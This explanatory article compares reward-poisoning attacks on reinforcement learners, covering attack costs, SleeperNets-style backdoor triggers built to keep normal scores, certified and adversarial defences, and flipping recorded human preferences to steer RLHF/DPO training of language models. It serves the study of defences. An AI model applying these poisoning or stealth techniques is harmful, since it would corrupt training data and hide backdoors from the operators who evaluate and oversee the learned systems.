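Liu and Lai calculate the cost for V-learning, an algorithm for several learners. They count each replaced action as 1 and each altered reward by the size of the change. For m learners and K episodes, the expected cost is at most

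2mHτ + a term that grows with √K.

The first term is the cost of exploration, and only the second remains if the attacker already has a target. A longer exploration phase raises this cost but yields a better target, because the target's shortfall from the attacker's optimum shrinks in proportion to about 1/√τ. Liu and Lai balance the two terms by setting τ = K^(2/3), which makes the total cost grow with K^(2/3) instead of √K. For a million episodes, these values are 10,000 and 1,000, so lacking a target would multiply the cost by about ten if the constants were equal.

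These are upper bounds, so a better method might narrow the difference. The guarantee for the search is also conservative. In an environment the size of the two-step example, with three states, two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 2. With a single learner and 10,000 exploratory episodes, the guarantee is only that the chosen target is within 1.98 of the attacker's best, with 95 per cent confidence. In the example itself, four well-chosen episodes are enough to reveal every reward.

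The guarantee for the attack phase also requires every target action to earn the learners a positive reward on average, because the attacker can punish other actions only by reporting a reward of 0. A reward minimiser may well find that the worst policy includes actions that earn nothing. It would then have to choose a slightly better policy or keep giving the learners false rewards for following the worst one.

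## How does the choice of goal change the attack's design and the defence?

An attacker without a target policy may have to search for one before it can steer the learner. The goal also affects how easily the attacker can check its progress and how easily an operator can notice the attack. The table compares the two goals for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the environment. "Clean rewards" are genuine rewards from a source the attacker can't reach, such as a private simulator.

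| | Reward-minimising attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must know | A harmful policy, or enough about the environment to find one, unless reversed rewards or a random target happen to work | The target policy; knowing the environment mainly reduces the tampering |
| Can it calculate its loss during training? | Only roughly, because the genuine rewards come from the policy before the tampered update | Yes, by comparing the learner's actions with the target's |
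| When can spending nearly stop? | Once the learner has adopted the harmful policy, if the attacker only penalises other actions; under reversal, only if that policy earns nothing | Once the learner has adopted the target, if the attacker leaves target actions alone |
| Usual measure of success | Fall in true return | Share of steps with the target action |
| What the defender sees on clean rewards | A fall in return | Anything from a collapse to no change |

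### What an operator can notice

A reward minimiser does damage by lowering the true return, so anyone who measures the learner on clean rewards can see the result. In the two-step example, a learner on left-trap scores −8, while a competent one scores 10. But the operator needs some idea of what a good score is, because someone who had never trained a learner there without interference might think −8 meant the task was hard.

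The rewards in the training log are a less reliable guide. If the attacker installed left-trap by reversing every reward, the log shows a healthy total of 8 per episode. If the attacker used the non-target penalty, which needs far less tampering, the log shows −8 once the learner follows the target policy, which reveals the damage.

With right-b as the target and a penalty of 2, the log and the clean rewards both show 9, which is unremarkable unless the operator knows that 10 is possible. To catch the kind of high-scoring target that Xu and Singh warned about, the operator would have to examine which products the learner recommends as well as how much it earns.

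### A trigger that preserves normal performance

In a backdoor attack, the learner behaves normally until a trigger pattern appears in its observations. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) gives the attacker two objectives. Let π⁺ be the policy learned under attack, π a policy learned without the attack, and a⁺ the action the attacker wants.

- Attack success: maximise the average probability that π⁺ takes a⁺ when the trigger is present.
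- Attack stealth: minimise the average of |V(π⁺) − V(π)| over normal states, where both values use the genuine rewards.

A reward minimiser wants the difference in the second objective to be large, whereas a backdoor attacker counts even an improvement in the learner's performance as a failure of stealth.

Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on six simulated tasks, including driving, Atari games and bitcoin trading. With the trigger present, the learners took the target action 100 per cent of the time on every task. Without it, their average return was between 96.5 and 100 per cent of an unpoisoned learner's, with values above 100 counted as 100. Each average covers only three runs, and the runs differed widely on some tasks. On a highway-merging task, one earlier attack succeeded 57 per cent of the time and reduced the learner's return by about 9 per cent. Another preserved the return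 completely but succeeded only 0.2 per cent of the time.

An operator who tests such a learner on clean rewards will see an ordinary score unless the tests happen to include the trigger. A defender might find better evidence by looking for outliers in the training rewards, since Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to individual rewards can become arbitrarily large.

In Rathbun and colleagues' attack, the attacker chooses the target action in advance and accepts whatever harm it does. They contrast this with BadRL, an earlier attack that selects the states where the target action is most harmful. To find those states, the BadRL attacker must first train a Q-network in the genuine environment, and they think such access is unlikely when the environment is proprietary. An attacker who wants to maximise harm therefore needs the same knowledge as a reward minimiser, even when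 the target action is fixed.

### Guarantees about value and guarantees about actions

Suppose a defender can prove that, whatever the attacker does within some limit, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

V(π̂) ≥ V(π*) − ε.

A reward minimiser can then lower the value of the learner's policy by at most ε. The guarantee protects against a targeted attacker only when the target policy's true value is below V(π*) − ε.

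In the two-step example, the best policy is worth 10, so a guarantee of 1 requires a value of at least 9. This rules out left-safe (3) and left-trap (−8) but permits right-b, so the attacker who sells product b can still succeed completely. A guarantee of 0.5 would stop that attacker, but even a guarantee of 0 can't rule out one of two equally valuable policies and permit the other.

A guarantee on average value can also allow rare disasters. If a learner follows right-a but takes left-trap in a fraction q of episodes, its value is 10 − 18q, so a guarantee that it loses at most 1 allows the trap in up to one episode in 18. A trigger that sends the learner into the trap once in a thousand episodes lowers the average by only 0.018.

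A defender could instead guarantee that the learner chooses the same action in every state as it would have without the attack. This stops both kinds of attacker, because an unchanged policy also keeps its value. However, the guarantee preserves any mistakes the learner would have made anyway, and it may protect little of the learner's reward if it covers only some states. Suppose it covers the choice at R but not the choice at the start. Half of the decisions on the learner's usual path are then protected, but an attacker who sends the learner left can still reduce its total reward from 10 to 3, or to −8 if the choice at L is also unprotected.

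### A defence against targeted reward changes

The defence in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* relies on the attacker changing the rewards no more than necessary. This attacker knows the whole environment and minimises the sum of the squared reward changes, so it has no reason to push a rival policy further below π† than its chosen margin. Any rival that the attack has pushed down therefore ends up exactly that margin below π†.

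The defender knows the transitions and the poisoned rewards, so it can identify π†, the optimal policy under those rewards. It can then check which other policies score below π† by exactly the margin.

For right-b with a margin of 0.5, the smallest change lowers the reward for a from 10 to 9.25 and raises the reward for b from 9 to 9.75. The defender finds right-a exactly 0.5 behind. If it knows the margin, it can work out that the real rewards must be 9.25 + x for a and 9.75 − x for b, where x is at least 0. Always choosing b could earn very little, since x might be large. Always choosing a guarantees only 9.25. Choosing each half the time earns 9.5 for every possible x, which is the best possible guarantee. The learner therefore earns 9.5 instead of the 9 it would earn without the defence.

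In general, the defended policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards. So although the defence assumes a targeted attacker, it protects the reward and doesn't necessarily restore the original actions. In a four-state chain, the defended policy scored 0.03, while the optimal policy scored 0.34 and the target apparently scored −0.42. (The paper's text associates −0.42 with the poisoned rewards, but then 0.03 would not be the claimed improvement.) For some environments and true rewards, the defended policy can do worse than the attacker's target.

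The defender usually has to guess an upper limit for the margin. If the guess is too low, the method returns π†. If it is too high and nobody has tampered with the rewards, the method may reject the best policy. With genuine rewards of 10 for a and 9 for b, a defender who allows for margins up to 1 would suspect that an attacker had favoured a, and would settle for an average reward of 9.5. An attacker who expects the defence can also choose a wide margin, but this requires larger changes to the rewards.

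A reward minimiser may leave no such pattern. After complete reversal, left-trap appears to beat the next-best policy by 11, so a defender who allows for margins up to 1 would accept it as the best.

### Training against reward minimisers

Sasnauskas and colleagues instead train their in-context learner alongside a population of reward-minimising attackers. During training, the learner predicts the best action from a record with some false rewards, and an oracle supplies the correct answers.

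In the main test, the learner chooses among five actions 500 times, always in the same state. Each action's average reward lies between 0 and 1, and the attacker can falsify the reward on 40 per cent of steps. The table gives the total regret, so lower figures are better for the learner. In the first column, each learner faces attackers trained against its own type.

| Learner | Trained attack | Random attack | No attack |
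|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with adversarial training | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Same transformer without it | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard method | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| crUCB, designed for corrupted rewards | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Adversarial training cut the regret under a trained attack by more than half and did little harm when there was no attack. It didn't help against random tampering. In the small grid world, it did more harm without an attack, where the defended learner earned 267 and the undefended one earned 307. Under attack, the defended learner earned 242, compared with 144 for the undefended one.

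The protection also depends on the type of attacker used in training. A learner trained only against fixed attacks had a regret of 88.1 when attackers could adapt to its past actions. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1, but raised the regret to 21.3 when there was no attack.

A regret of 24.2 over 500 steps is about 0.05 per step. A learner that always chose an action worth 0.05 less than the best would have about the same regret, so the result offers little reassurance against an attacker who wants to promote a particular near-best action.

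### Certifying actions and total reward separately

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) offers both kinds of guarantee for offline learning. The attacker can add, remove or rewrite whole recorded episodes. The defender divides the episodes into, say, 50 groups and trains a separate policy on each, and these subpolicies vote on every action. Adding or removing one episode affects only one subpolicy. An attacker who makes K such changes can move at most K votes from the winning action to the runner-up, so the winner stays the same if it leads by more than 2K votes.

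The first certificate is the number of changes the learner can withstand in a given state before its action might differ. The second is a lower bound on its total reward. To calculate it, the defender lists every action that K changes could produce in each state, follows all the resulting paths, and takes the lowest total. This assumes a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state.

The same attack can look quite different under the two certificates. Suppose that in the two-step example 45 of 50 subpolicies vote for right at the start, while at R 28 vote for a and 22 for b. An attacker who can change ten votes can't alter the first decision but can reverse the second. The defender can certify a total reward of at least 9, which frustrates a reward minimiser, but can't certify the action at R, the only thing the seller of b cares about. If the close vote were at the start instead,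 the certified total would fall to 3, or to −8 if the attacker could also swing the vote at L.

Voting can reduce performance, because each subpolicy is trained on only a fraction of the data. On the Atari game Breakout, a vote of 50 subpolicies scored about 60, compared with 98 for a single policy trained on all of it, though scores varied greatly. Voting reduced performance slightly on the game Freeway and not at all on a simulated highway.

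One variant adds up the votes from several consecutive states. Wu and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of actions guaranteed to include every action the attacker could force is then NP-complete, whereas checking whether the attacker can change the action at all takes polynomial time. They conclude that the best targeted attack is harder to find than the best untargeted one. However, their untargeted attacker only has to force a different action, which may do no harm. A reward minimiser has to force a harmful one, so the result doesn't show that its task is easier than a targeted attacker's.

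*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides two separate certificates, one for the stability of the agent's actions and one for a lower bound on its expected total reward. It uses differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of individual records, and reports significantly stronger results than earlier defences.

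### Poisoning human preferences

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* considers a targeted attacker who can flip people's recorded choices between two answers to the same prompt, but can't add new ones. The attacker tries to bring the policy learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO) within a small distance of π† with as few flips as possible.

The analysis covers log-linear policies, where an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of its numerical features. Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient, a vector that gives the direction and strength of the data's influence on them. Flipping one choice changes the gradient by a fixed vector, which is proportional to the difference between the two answers' features and doesn't depend on the current weights. The attacker therefore has to choose flips whose vectors add up to the opposite of g†, the genuine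 data's gradient at the target policy.

If each answer's feature vector has a length of at most 1, an exact attack needs at least

‖g†‖ / (2β)

flips, where β is a DPO setting that scales the effect of each comparison. With ‖g†‖ = 2 and β = 0.1, the minimum is ten. The paper also gives conditions under which no attack with K flips can meet its criterion for success, because the available vectors are too weak or point in too many different directions. These conditions can reassure a defender about one target policy, but each new target needs its own check.

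Deciding whether a suitable set of flips exists is NP-hard in general. The paper proposes two approximate methods, one that aims for the fewest flips in small datasets and a faster one for an attacker with a fixed budget. In a test with 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both methods found exactly the seven flips that the researchers had planted. The resulting policy was about 0.224 away from the one trained on genuine choices, and in the experiments on this dataset the attacked policies were within about 0.012 of their targets.

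The researchers chose the flips first and derived the target from them, so they knew a solution existed. The test shows that the methods can recover a feasible attack, but not that attackers could install any policy they chose. For neural networks, a flip's effect generally depends on the current weights, which makes the calculation harder.

### Does reading the answers replace the search?

An attacker with access to the dataset can read both answers and see which one people preferred, so it already knows which is worse by their standards. If each answer is a complete response to its prompt, no later states follow in which a bad choice could turn out well. The data therefore contains much of what a reward minimiser would otherwise have to search for.

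Such an attacker could flip every choice, which is the counterpart of reversing every reward. For log-linear policies, the DPO formula implies that training on the flipped choices moves the weights as far from the starting model's as training on the genuine choices would, but in the opposite direction. The resulting policy favours the answers that people rejected, but it need not be the worst possible policy, because DPO also keeps the weights close to the starting model's.

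The attacker may also know what bad behaviour looks like but be unable to cause it. For example, if people only compared pairs of polite, accurate answers, flipping their choices may not teach the model to give a dangerous one. To use only a few flips, the attacker also has to calculate their effects, which requires knowing the answers' features and the training settings, and it may not know enough about these.

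Reading people's comparisons is less helpful to the attacker when they compare single steps of a longer task. In the two-step example, judges who saw only the immediate rewards would prefer left over right, and an attacker who flipped that choice would steer the learner towards the best path.
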